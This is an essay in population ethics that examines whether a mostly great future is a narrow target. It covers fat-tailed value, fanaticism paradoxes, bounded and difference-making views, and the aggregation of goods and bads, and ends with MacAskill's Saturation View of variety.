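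The table compares each civilisation with one that devotes everything to the best use. That may set the standard too high, because a best feasible future only has to be at the 99.99th percentile. If a future at that percentile put 2% of its resources into a use 1,000 times better than the rest, its hundred parcels would be worth 2,098, and our civilisation worth 1,099 would be mostly great. Linear views are as fussy as the table suggests only if there is at least a one-in-10,000 chance that people will devote most of the universe to something close to the best use, which they would probably have to do on purpose.

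### Evidence for a fat tail

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers all have fat-tailed distributions. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If "a few" means five, each of those seconds was worth about 60 million ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would really have made the trade.

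Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) report a small survey in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. In 2019 they paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1.75 each to describe the most intense pleasures and pains they could remember. They discarded 13 of the 110 responses, which seemed to come from bots or people who weren't taking the questions seriously. The main question was how many times more intense the top experience had been than the second, and the median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain.

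Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note that about six steps of this size lead from the mildest experiences to ones roughly a hundred times as intense. This may exaggerate the range, because in a heavy-tailed distribution the gap between the top two experiences is usually bigger than the gaps below it. When they simulated people who each remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of intensity follows a bell curve, matched the answers better than an ordinary bell curve. But their lognormal curve has only a moderately fat tail. The most intense 1% of its experiences account for about 9% of the total intensity, compared with 91% of the value in the example above.

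The respondents also rated the same experiences from 0 to 10. More than 85% described a larger ratio between experiences than their ratings implied. For example, someone might rate two pains 10 and 9 but call the first twice as bad as the second. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that people rate their most intense experiences too close together at the top of the scale. People may also exaggerate when asked "how many times worse?" The survey was a pilot that relied on memory, and its authors recommend a larger one with questions that test for exaggeration.

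Even a perfect survey would give evidence only about human brains, which are all much alike. Moorhouse and MacAskill think larger and more complex minds might have a far higher ceiling. That is possible, but the survey is not really evidence for it. The survey also measured intensity, and many people who value knowledge or friendship for its own sake would deny that the most intense life is the best one.

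The analogy with health programmes has a different weakness. Moorhouse and MacAskill, citing Toby Ord, say that the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes also seems to be fat-tailed. But these programmes all produce roughly the same thing, longer and healthier lives, and differ in how cheaply they do it. An advanced civilisation would probably have found efficient ways to make whatever it wanted. The worry is that it would want the wrong things, and the cost of preventing malaria is little evidence of how much worse those things would be. The comparison does show that people can go on funding programmes that achieve far less than others they could have chosen.

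In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. That is surely right if we count every arrangement of atoms, but the argument concerns uses that people are likely to choose, and nobody would choose most of those arrangements. They also point out that value per unit of resources would be fat-tailed if it were the product of many separate qualities. This is a better reason, but it is only as strong as the case for multiplying those qualities.

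### Uncertainty about the tail

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that we needn't be sure the tail is fat. If we average a thin-tailed distribution with a fat-tailed one, the result is fat-tailed, because far enough out nearly all the probability comes from the fat-tailed one. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman's work on catastrophic climate change as an example of this effect.

Suppose we think there is a 90% chance that the best use of resources is only twice as good as the ordinary use, and a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times as good. If the ordinary use is worth 1 either way, the expected value of the best use is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101.8, more than 100 times that of the ordinary use. But there is still a 90% chance that a civilisation that settled every galaxy and made only ordinary use of them would be mostly great. So the small chance that the best use is far better gives us a strong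 reason to look for it, but doesn't make it likely that the target is narrow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a utilitarian might also have aims that don't require filling every galaxy with the best arrangement, such as trying to create infinite value, trading acausally with distant civilisations or bargaining with beings who might be simulating us. A civilisation would pursue the most promising options first, so extra galaxies would add less and less value. But they argue that such a view would still be very fussy, because few societies would devote themselves to anything so unusual.

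### Fanaticism

Many people reject linear views because these views rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The gamble's expected value is at least 0.000009, which on a linear view is about 90 million billion times the value of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that there is something wrong with valuing the gamble so highly, whether or not anyone should take it.

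Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* how hard it is to avoid such conclusions. They imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 99.8%. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by a thousandth of its previous value. After 693 trades her chance is about a half. After 50,000 it is less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

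Each trade looked like a good one. If every happy year is worth the same, each trade also multiplied the expected value of her ticket by 9.99, so someone with a linear view of her own life would never stop trading. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has to do one of three things:

- It can be *reckless* and give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize.
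- It can be *timid* and sometimes refuse a tiny drop in probability however much the prize grows.
- It can reject transitivity, so that a chain of improvements need not lead to anything better.

If we rank gambles by expected value, a theory is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. Without a limit, for any sure thing and any probability *p*, some prize is worth more than 1/*p* times as much, so a gamble with probability *p* of winning that prize ranks above the sure thing. A theory is therefore still reckless if each galaxy adds less value than the last but the total has no upper limit.

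Recklessness applies to disasters too. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism to imply that every bad outcome is less bad than a tiny chance of some far greater disaster. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, someone with a linear view might therefore give up a guaranteed utopia to avoid a minute risk of suffering on a vast enough scale.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

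In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson thinks we should accept the fanatical conclusion. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can certainly save one life by buying mosquito nets. She could instead fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. There is a minute chance that her donation would allow infinitely many blissful lives to exist. According to expected value theory, funding the research is better even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and the same would be true for a large enough finite number of lives. Wilkinson admits that this goes strongly against his own intuition.

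But he doubts we should trust such intuitions. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If we tend to treat 1% as zero, we can learn little from our reaction to 0.001%. This is a good reply to people who object only to very long odds, but it is less useful for explaining why someone would refuse a 10% chance of the best future.

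Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value produces good results only over many repetitions, and each of us lives once. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so even very unlikely gambles will eventually succeed if enough people take them. This answer is more convincing for charitable donations than for the fate of humanity, because a civilisation that gambles its existence and loses cannot try again. The policy would produce good results only if many other civilisations faced similar gambles, although Wilkinson thinks it plausible that the universe contains infinitely many decision-makers.

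Refusing to be reckless also has strange consequences. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle that gives us a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. We can change it so that winning gives a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. That is clearly an improvement. We can repeat this kind of change, each time saving ten times as many people in the likely case and one fewer in the unlikely case. After a thousand changes, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise save nobody. If every change was an improvement, this must be better than the original raffle. But a timid theory may imply that no number of lives can make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9%.

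Timid theories also make our choices depend on places we cannot affect. If value has a ceiling and wonderful civilisations in remote galaxies have already brought the universe close to it, ending extreme poverty on Earth would be a trivial improvement. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. A linear view avoids these objections because it is separable, but separability also makes it fanatical.

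### Keeping linear value without the long shots

Some people hope to avoid fanaticism by ignoring very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas reply that this makes the value of an option depend on how finely we describe its outcomes. For example, an even chance of ten happy years sounds well worth having, but each precise way those years might unfold has a tiny probability. If we ignored all of them, we would have to count the chance as worth nothing.

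In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) tries to justify maximising expected value in ordinary choices, with a principled limit that excludes extreme ones. He points out that even if each life saved adds the same amount of value, the standard axioms for ranking gambles don't require us to maximise the expected number of lives saved. So someone could think every flourishing galaxy is equally good and still refuse to risk one for a small chance of billions.

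She would not have a linear view in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense, because they define amounts of value by gambles. If she satisfies the axioms, their scale represents her caution as a belief that each extra galaxy adds less value than the last. If there is some chance of winning so small that she would refuse the gamble however large the prize, her view puts an upper limit on value on their scale.

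## Views on which value has a ceiling

A bounded view avoids fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how valuable the world can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that nearly all such views are fussy, although they look easygoing because a modest civilisation might get most of the way to the limit. Their argument depends on what the limit applies to and how goods and bads combine within it.

We can check the argument with a simple curve. Suppose a civilisation puts *x* units of resources to good use, and the value of this is

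f(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + S)

Value has a ceiling of 1, and S is the amount of resources that yields half that value. If S is one star system, one flourishing system is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9 and 99 are worth 0.99. Common-sense utopia stays around a single star, so it only just counts as mostly great at this value of S.

### A ceiling on the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural bounded view puts the ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. Humanity then adds to whatever value other civilisations have already created. There are very probably many of them, because on leading cosmological theories the observable universe is a tiny fraction of the whole, which may be infinite. Humanity can therefore move the total only along a short stretch of the curve, which is nearly straight if the curve is smooth. Twice the resources then add about twice the value, as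 on a linear view.

If there are B flourishing star systems elsewhere, humanity adds f(B + *x*) − f(B). The table divides this by the most humanity could add with all 10²² reachable stars, keeping S at one star system.

| Flourishing systems elsewhere | Value of common-sense utopia | Value of using half the reachable stars well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.67 |
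| 10²⁴ | 1 × 10⁻²² | 0.50 |

A thousand flourishing systems anywhere in the universe are enough to reduce common-sense utopia to a thousandth of the value of the best feasible future. But if a civilisation spreads, about a thousand well-used systems of its own would make its future mostly great, so this reduction alone doesn't make the target narrow. The view becomes roughly linear only when the good elsewhere is large compared with everything we could reach.

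Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a similar result for several views that do not simply add up wellbeing. They ask how such views rank our options when there is a large "background population" that we cannot affect. Take the average view, on which the value of a world is the average wellbeing in it. If Z individuals with average wellbeing *c* exist anyway, adding *n* people with average wellbeing *w* changes the overall average by

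*n*(*w* − *c*) / (*n* + Z)

When Z is much larger than *n*, this is almost exactly proportional to *n*. The average view then agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is *c*. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the same holds for variable-value views, which multiply average wellbeing by a bounded function of population size. Their theorems do not cover views that put a ceiling on total value, but a large background makes the value function closer to linear there too.

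Tarsney and Thomas estimate the size of the real background, starting with a very cautious count that includes only mammals. If 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, and each lived ten years on average, there have been about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past individuals. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10²⁰. Even if they weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the background is over a thousand times the present human population.

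But the width of the target depends on how the background compares with humanity's possible future population, which could be much larger than its present one. In their main example, Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10¹⁷ future people with good lives and a background whose average wellbeing is zero. If the background contains 10¹³ individuals, a future with half as many people has 99.99% of the value on the average view, so size hardly matters. If it contains 10²⁰, as it might with a thousand other civilisations like ours, half the people bring about half the value. Humanity's future could also be far larger than 10¹⁷ people. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation that settled the stars could support 10³² century-long lives. Earth's past animals are too few to make value roughly proportional to population over that range, so the argument needs a very large number of aliens. In the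 published version, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) say it is plausible that the background exceeds the entire population of our future light cone, the region we could ever affect, by orders of magnitude.

The average wellbeing of those aliens also matters. If the background population is mostly small, short-lived animals, the critical level is close to zero and the average view works much like the total view. If it is mostly aliens with far better lives than ours, the average view implies that adding billions of happy humans would make the universe worse.

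If the universe is infinite, the total may already be at the ceiling, in which case humanity can add nothing and the formula can't guide choices. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that in such a world, someone with the average view should adopt the critical-level view that it approaches. In either case, a ceiling on the value of the whole universe loses much of its appeal, because a view that acts like a linear one also favours the long shots that the ceiling was meant to rule out.

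### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Someone with an easygoing view can avoid these problems by applying the ceiling only to the value humanity adds. On this difference-making view, the number of flourishing civilisations elsewhere doesn't affect how much ours is worth. The ceiling also has to be low enough for humanity to approach it, or the view will be nearly linear again.

The main objection comes from Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022), who show in *On the desire to make a difference* that people who care about the difference they make and are cautious about risk can prefer an option that is worse for the world in a very clear sense. A ceiling is one source of such caution, because it makes a large gain count for less than in proportion to its size.

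Suppose distant galaxies are equally likely to be empty or to contain a civilisation worth 10 units of good. Humanity can stay at home and add 10 units in either case. Or it can send everything to those galaxies, which adds 21 units if they are empty and nothing if they are inhabited.

| | Galaxies empty | Galaxies occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Total good if humanity stays | 10 | 20 |
| Total good if humanity goes | 21 | 10 |

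Staying gives an even chance of a universe worth 10 or 20, and going gives an even chance of 10 or 21. Going is at least as likely as staying to reach any given total, and more likely to reach 21, so it *stochastically dominates* staying. Yet if S is 10 units, a bounded difference-making view gives staying a value of 0.5 and going an expected value of only 0.34. Staying is therefore better on this view, even though anyone who simply wanted the universe to be good would go.

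Greaves and colleagues also find that difference-making preferences can lead to collective defeat, where the combined result is worse because everyone acts on them. For example, a million civilisations might each choose between adding 10 units for certain and an independent 50% chance of adding 21. With S at 10, each would take the certain 10, for a total of 10 million. If they had all gambled, the total would almost certainly have been close to 10.5 million.

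Ignoring everything outside our own causal future is a closely related way to shrink the background. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can bring people with identical values into conflict. Suppose Anna acts first and Ben acts later, and each tries to maximise average wellbeing from their own time onwards. Anna can create one person at level 0 who will be dead by Ben's time, or one at level −1 who will live during it. Ben can then create three people at level 5 or one at level 6. If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, for an average of 3 by Anna's count. If she creates the person at −1, Ben creates three people at 5 because they offset the bad life more than one person at 6 would, and the average is 3.5. So Anna creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at 5.

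These results count against a difference-making view, but someone might accept them. People care about their own contribution, and a parent may want her children to flourish however many other children are flourishing. But she isn't claiming that the world contains more good when the children who flourish are her own. The question of how good the future would be was supposed to be impartial, and a difference-making view gives special weight to one civilisation.

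### Separate and joint aggregation

Suppose we accept a low ceiling on humanity's contribution. Real futures also contain bads, such as lives full of suffering, and there are two ways to fit them in. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling, while separate aggregation applies a function to each and then combines the results. With *g* units of good and *b* units of bad, and the same curve for both,

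- joint: V = f(*g* − *b*)
- separate: V = f(*g*) − f(*b*)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a mixed future, with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, with a pure future that has 5 units of good and no bad. If S is one unit, joint aggregation gives the mixed future 0.90 and the pure one 0.83. Separate aggregation gives them 0.41 and 0.83, so the pure future ranks higher.

The difference is enormous at the scale of the reachable universe. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² star systems, S is one star system, and bads take up one system's worth of resources. Under separate aggregation, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads subtract f(1) = 0.5, so a flaw in one part in 10²² halves the value of the future. Under joint aggregation, the same flaw reduces the value by about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's wealth today, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion,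 is about four millionths of a cent.

The choice of benchmark barely loosens the limit on bads. If even a future at the 99.99th percentile had one system's worth of bads, its value would be 0.5, and a mostly-great future could then have three systems' worth instead of one.

Separate aggregation also has a strange implication about growth. Suppose a civilisation puts 99% of its resources to good use and 1% to bad use, whatever its size.

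| Star systems settled | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | almost 0 | 1.00 |

Under separate aggregation, this civilisation should stop expanding at about ten star systems. Beyond that, its goods have almost reached their ceiling, while its bads can still grow a lot. So the view is fussy only about civilisations that spread. If people were likely to stay in a few systems and keep suffering low, good futures would be common on this view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to spread.

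They also consider it plausible that the worst possible world is much further below zero than the best is above it, perhaps with no limit to how bad things can get. This would make separate aggregation even fussier. If bads keep counting at their initial rate instead of levelling off, half a system's worth of bads would halve the value of the future, and a full system's worth would cancel all the good in the universe.

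Giving bads a floor does not easily solve the problem. Suppose S is one star system and a world contains a million systems of bads and no goods. Making the bads a thousand times as extensive would reduce the world's value by slightly less than a millionth, so under separate aggregation, adding a millionth of a system of goods would outweigh the change. Giving goods a higher ceiling than bads leads to a different absurdity, in which enough copies of a mostly miserable world are good overall. If goods can reach 2 and bads only −1, a world with one system of bads and a hundredth of a system of goods is worth −0.48, but a million copies of it are worth about 1.

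Moorhouse and MacAskill still think separate aggregation is the more natural method. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* disagreed, because it isn't clear whether we should sort moments, whole lives or galaxies into goods and bads. This is a serious objection, because the choice can change how good a future looks. Imagine a universe where every galaxy is flourishing overall but 1% of the lives in each are miserable. If we count by galaxies, there are no bads and the future is nearly perfect. If we count by lives, the bads reach their own ceiling and the future is nearly worthless. If we count by moments, even a happy life adds to the bads each time someone has a headache. The 10²² result depends on a choice of unit that nobody has yet justified.

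### Ceilings between a star system and the universe

So far S has been one star system, about the largest it can be if common-sense utopia is to be mostly great. With a higher ceiling, a future can contain far more bads and still be mostly great under separate aggregation. In each row below, S is a different share of all reachable resources. The middle column gives the share a civilisation must use well if it creates no bads, and the last gives the bads it can create if it uses everything else well.

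| S | Good use needed for a mostly-great future | Bads it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| One star system | 1 part in 10²² | 1 part in 10²² |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| 100% | 33% | 23% |
| 1,000% | 48% | 25% |

With S at a tenth of all resources, a perfect future is worth 1/1.1 = 0.909, so a mostly-great one must be worth at least 0.455. A civilisation can reach this by using 8.3% of its resources well and leaving the rest idle, or by putting 8.1% to bad use and the other 91.9% to good use. It can't waste that much and also do that much harm. If it uses only 20% well and leaves most of the rest idle, it can put only 2.7% to bad use.

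Such a ceiling also greatly weakens the argument about the best use of resources. If the best use is ten times as good as the ordinary one, a civilisation needs to devote none of its resources to it, rather than 44%, because putting everything to ordinary use already gives a score of 0.55. If the best use is a thousand times as good, the civilisation needs to devote about 8% to it instead of 50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that, on bounded views, a civilisation can make up for inefficiency by using more resources, or can get things right rarely but often enough.

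MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to this kind of proposal in a footnote, saying that as the ceiling rises, the view looks more linear and becomes fussy for the same reasons. The table shows that this is true once S is as large as everything within reach, but not when S is a tenth of that. Whether needing 8% of the universe in nearly the best use still makes the target narrow depends on how people are likely to behave.

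Their other reply is harder to answer. Most people are drawn to a ceiling because common-sense utopia seems so good, but if S is a tenth of all resources, that utopia is worth only about 10⁻²¹ of the best feasible future. The view is therefore easygoing about galactic civilisations, but it implies that the society that motivated it is practically worthless.

The position of the ceiling also looks arbitrary. There are 22 powers of ten between one star system and the whole reachable universe, and on this view even 1% of bads is tolerable only if S lies in roughly the top two. Nothing about happiness or freedom suggests that value should level off there. Suppose we set S at a tenth of what we thought we could reach, and astronomers then discovered that a billion times more was within reach. If S stayed the same, the tolerable share of bads would fall from 8% to one part in ten billion. If we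 raised S in proportion, a discovery about distant galaxies would have made the same society much less valuable on an absolute scale. A defender needs some independent reason for value to level off where it does, such as a shortage of new kinds of good things, the idea behind the Saturation View.

### Scale-tipping and the case for extinction

Joint aggregation with a low ceiling is the only easygoing view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find among those they examine. They object that it lets a tiny change transform a future's value. A future with a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to balance them would be exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would move the balance from 0 to one star system of good and, with S at one system, raise the value from 0 to 0.5. If equal amounts of good and bad cancel out, a change of about one part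 in 10¹⁸ would turn a worthless future into a mostly-great one.

Joint aggregation also gives implausible verdicts when the balance is far from perfect, so it isn't enough for a defender to reply that such a perfect balance would almost never occur. If 51% of the reachable universe is flourishing and 49% is in equally intense misery, the goods still exceed the bads by 2 × 10²⁰ star systems, and the value of that future is indistinguishable from 1. Abolishing all the misery would be an improvement so small that almost no risk would be worth taking to achieve it. For anyone who finds this monstrous, it is a stronger reason to reject the view than scale-tipping is.

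Joint aggregation may also favour extinction. If goods have a low ceiling and bads have no floor, the worst futures are much worse than the best are good. Suppose S is one star system and bads keep counting at their initial rate. The best feasible future is then worth 1, and a universe filled with bads is worth −10²². The view implies that near-term extinction is better than a gamble between these two futures if the chance of the worst is more than about one in 10²². If S is instead a tenth of all resources, that chance would have to exceed about 8%, so the problem is much less severe with an intermediate ceiling.

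A floor would remove the preference for extinction but lead to reckless choices in bad worlds. With the same curve above and below zero and S at one system, a world with 99 star systems' worth of net bads has a value of −0.99. On this view, a coin toss between cancelling those bads and adding any amount of further suffering would be better than leaving the world as it is, since its expected value is never below −0.5.

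*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* raises this problem against every view with an upper bound, arguing that such views either have implausible implications about very bad futures or strongly favour extinction. The problem therefore counts against separate aggregation as well as joint aggregation, and can't be a reason to prefer the separate method. MacAskill and Moorhouse note one exception, which is that even a view without a floor might favour humanity's survival if aliens would settle our part of the universe after we had gone and would be more likely than us to fill it with misery.

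### Average wellbeing times a function of population

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* proposed a way to keep a ceiling without scale-tipping. The proposal multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly. When average wellbeing is negative, it is multiplied by the population size itself, because additional misery doesn't seem to matter less as the population grows. MacAskill identified this as the simplest kind of variable-value view and credited it to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, although Ng's version did not treat worlds with negative average wellbeing differently. Tarsney and Thomas trace such views to a 1983 paper by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, and note that Ng discussed one in 1989 as "Theory X′".

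Adding one happy star system to a million galaxies of misery and a million of happiness changes neither the average nor the population much, so the value stays close to zero. MacAskill agreed this was neat, but he wasn't sure the proposal otherwise differed much from joint aggregation. It does differ for the universe that is 49% misery. If happy lives count as 1 and miserable ones as −1, the average is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so it has only 2% of the value of a universe where everybody is happy. Under the proposal, a mostly-great future can still contain up to 25% miserable lives, which makes the proposal both easygoing and much more sensible than joint aggregation.

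MacAskill raised three other objections. The view has to be a difference-making one, or a large background will make it linear in practice. It probably makes near-term extinction look very good, because misery counts in full and happiness doesn't. It also violates separability. For instance, suppose a future's value is its average wellbeing multiplied by *n*/(*n* + S), where *n* is the number of people and S is 100 billion. Ten trillion people at a wellbeing level of 100 then have a future worth 99. If ten trillion more people at level 50 are added in distant galaxies and affect nobody, the value falls to about 75, although the newcomers on their own would have been worth almost 50.

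The commenter accepted these as important weaknesses and said they were part of the reason for favouring the total view.

The proposal limits how much value population size can add, but not how much average wellbeing can add. If future minds could be a thousand times as well off as the happiest humans, a society of happy humans, however large, would have at most a thousandth of the value of a society of such minds. A defender could also put a ceiling on wellbeing, but would then have to say how good a life can get before further improvements stop mattering much, and people who already have good lives may not want to accept that limit.

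## A view on which near-duplicates count for less

Value might have a ceiling because there are only so many kinds of good thing, and a large enough civilisation would eventually have to repeat them. MacAskill and Christian Tarsney have developed this idea into a theory called the Saturation View. MacAskill published a quick first draft, Forethought's *The Saturation View*, on 24 April 2026 and expects it to contain errors. He was still working through readers' comments in May, and he and Tarsney plan to turn the draft into a joint academic paper.

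### The monoculture problem

MacAskill starts with two worlds of the same size. In Variety, vast numbers of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two of them are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life. He thinks Variety is better, but almost every prominent theory of population ethics accepts two principles that together imply the opposite:

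- *Pareto*: if the same people exist in two worlds, and the first is better for someone and worse for nobody, the first world is better.
- *Anonymity*: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains a gardener with a wellbeing level of 100, a composer at 98 and an explorer at 95.

1. Raise the composer and the explorer to 100 while keeping their lives as different as before. By Pareto, this world is better than Variety.
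2. Now compare it with a world of three identical gardeners at 100. Both worlds have three people at 100, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
3. The three gardeners are therefore better than the original trio.

The argument doesn't depend on adding up wellbeing. Average and egalitarian views also prefer Homogeneity, because it has the higher average wellbeing and is perfectly equal. Digital minds could make this matter in practice, because a civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources and then copy it without limit. On nearly all existing theories, the best possible future would consist almost entirely of such copies. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

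The most efficient unit to copy might be larger than one mind. When MacAskill published replies to comments on *The Saturation View* in May 2026, one reader responded that a good friendship may require two people who differ. If so, the unit would be a community, or perhaps an improved Earth. The reader did not think endless copies of such an Earth would be obviously worse than a more varied universe.

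### Whether variety matters for its own sake

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has yet experienced. It never happens, because a civilisation repeats another, very slightly better moment for ever. This feels to him like a tremendous loss. He also thinks few of us would choose to relive our single best moment endlessly, even if we could never get bored, and he sees no reason to want variety within a life but not across lives.

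Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's Forum post *The Saturation View* (2026), suspects that we cannot really imagine never getting bored. The example has already fixed everyone's wellbeing, including any loss from boredom, so anyone who then objects to the repetition is counting the boredom twice. A reader on the discussion site LessWrong suggests testing this by removing memory. If he could not remember either of two experiences, he would choose the better one, even if he had already had it many times. People who share his reaction have little reason to value variety except for its effects.

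The physicist Adrian Kent had discussed the value of copies several years earlier, in *Replication Ethics* (2017). He imagines that we can scan the brain of a dying woman, Alice, and run the rest of her life as software a billion times, or instead run the rest of a billion different people's lives once each. None of the copies would know about the others. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that the billion Alices would be less good.

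Kent distinguishes the view that extra copies are worth less than the first from the stronger view that they are worth nothing. If exact copies are worth nothing, a copy in which one spot in Alice's visual field briefly changes shade can't be worth much either, because the change hardly alters her life. An AI that disregarded only exact copies might fill the universe with trivial variations on whichever life needed the fewest resources to run. To prevent this, Kent says, we would need a measure of how different two lives are.

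### How the view measures variety

The Saturation View uses such a measure. It represents each possible kind of experience as a point in a space, with similar kinds close together. MacAskill compares the space to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Each good experience sends current to the lamps at its own point and nearby, in proportion to how good it is. The more current a lamp already has, the less any extra brightens it, and no lamp can exceed a certain brightness. The value of a world is the total light from its good experiences minus a total for its bad ones, calculated the same way.

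In symbols, each experience has a type *t*ᵢ and a wellbeing level *u*ᵢ, which is not part of its type. The current that good experiences send to a point *s* is

I⁺(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ × κ(*d*(*t*ᵢ, *s*) / R(*u*ᵢ))

Here *d* is the distance between two types, and R is how far the experience's light reaches. The function κ equals 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 at the edge of its reach. I⁻(*s*) is the matching sum for bad experiences, and the value of the world is

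V = ∫ C(*s*) [φ(I⁺(*s*)) − φ(I⁻(*s*))] dμ(*s*)

The function φ rises from 0 towards 1 with diminishing returns, C(*s*) is the most value available at *s*, and μ measures the size of each part of the space. MacAskill assumes that C has a finite total, which gives value an upper and a lower bound.

He illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells hold different kinds of clearly good or bad experience, and the centre cell holds experiences that are barely good or bad. An experience in an outer cell spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A cell that receives *x* units gives off *x*/(*x* + 1) units of light.

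Suppose a world has two experiences worth 3 and 5 in one corner, one worth 6 in the edge cell beside it, and one worth −4 in another corner. The first corner's 8 units spread over four cells, which get 2 each. The edge cell's 6 units add 1 to each of six cells, including those four, so four cells have 3 units and two have 1. Their total light is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The bad experience puts 1 unit into each of four cells, for a total of 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the world is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

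We can use the same grid to compare a monoculture with a varied world. If 90 units of wellbeing all belong to one edge cell, six cells receive 15 units each and the world is worth 5.6. If the eight outer kinds share the 90 units equally, the world is worth 8.1. With more wellbeing, the varied world can approach 9, while the monoculture always stays below 6.

This view also gives MacAskill a principled reason to stop trading certainty for ever larger prizes, as in the devil's offers that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Once a civilisation has nearly filled the space, ten times as much wellbeing can only add more of what it already has in abundance, so it isn't worth any significant extra risk.

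### How much of the space a joyful future could miss

In his May replies, MacAskill concludes that eutopia is a very narrow target if the Saturation View is even roughly right. A future containing only joyful, highly diverse lives could still achieve just a small fraction of the possible value, because those lives might all be human-like and leave out the forms that AI or alien minds could take. He is replying to the researcher Katja Grace, who doubts that value is as fragile as Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky's example was one experience repeated for ever, but MacAskill's conclusion also applies to futures that none of their inhabitants would find monotonous.

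This does not follow just from preferring Variety to Homogeneity. Someone could think variety makes a world only 5% better, so a monoculture would lose very little. Even in MacAskill's grid, a monoculture in an edge cell can approach two-thirds of the maximum, which is enough to be mostly great. The target becomes narrow only if each kind of experience covers a tiny part of the space and a civilisation has enough resources to fill the parts it knows about.

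To see how these assumptions interact, suppose the space has 1,000 equal regions that do not light one another, and the curve is the same as before. Human-like experiences occupy ten of the regions.

| Units of wellbeing | Value if human-like only | Value if spread over all regions | Human-like future as a share of the varied one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 91% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 51% |
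| 100 | 9.1 | 91 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 999 | 1% |

Staying human-like loses little value until the ten regions start to fill up. In the first row, the view is almost linear, and the target is narrow mainly because leaving resources unused loses value. In the last row, size hardly matters. A civilisation that used only 1% of its million units, but spread them over every region, would still achieve 91% of the possible value.

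It is unclear which row describes humanity's future. MacAskill prefers a version in which near-copies count almost fully until their number is enormous. He suggests, as an example, that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies for one type to reach half its maximum value. This makes the theory more plausible in ordinary cases, but it means that a civilisation would lose little value by staying human-like unless it had vast resources.

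The other assumption is that human-like experience takes up a small part of the space. If it filled 600 of the 1,000 regions, a joyful human-like future would be mostly great in every row. MacAskill thinks each type lights very little because, intuitively, coming close to the best possible world would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If one life could light at most one part in 10²⁴ of the space, a hundred billion lives could light at most one part in ten trillion. But if the basic unit is an experience, and each person has a billion distinct ones, the limit rises to 0.01%.

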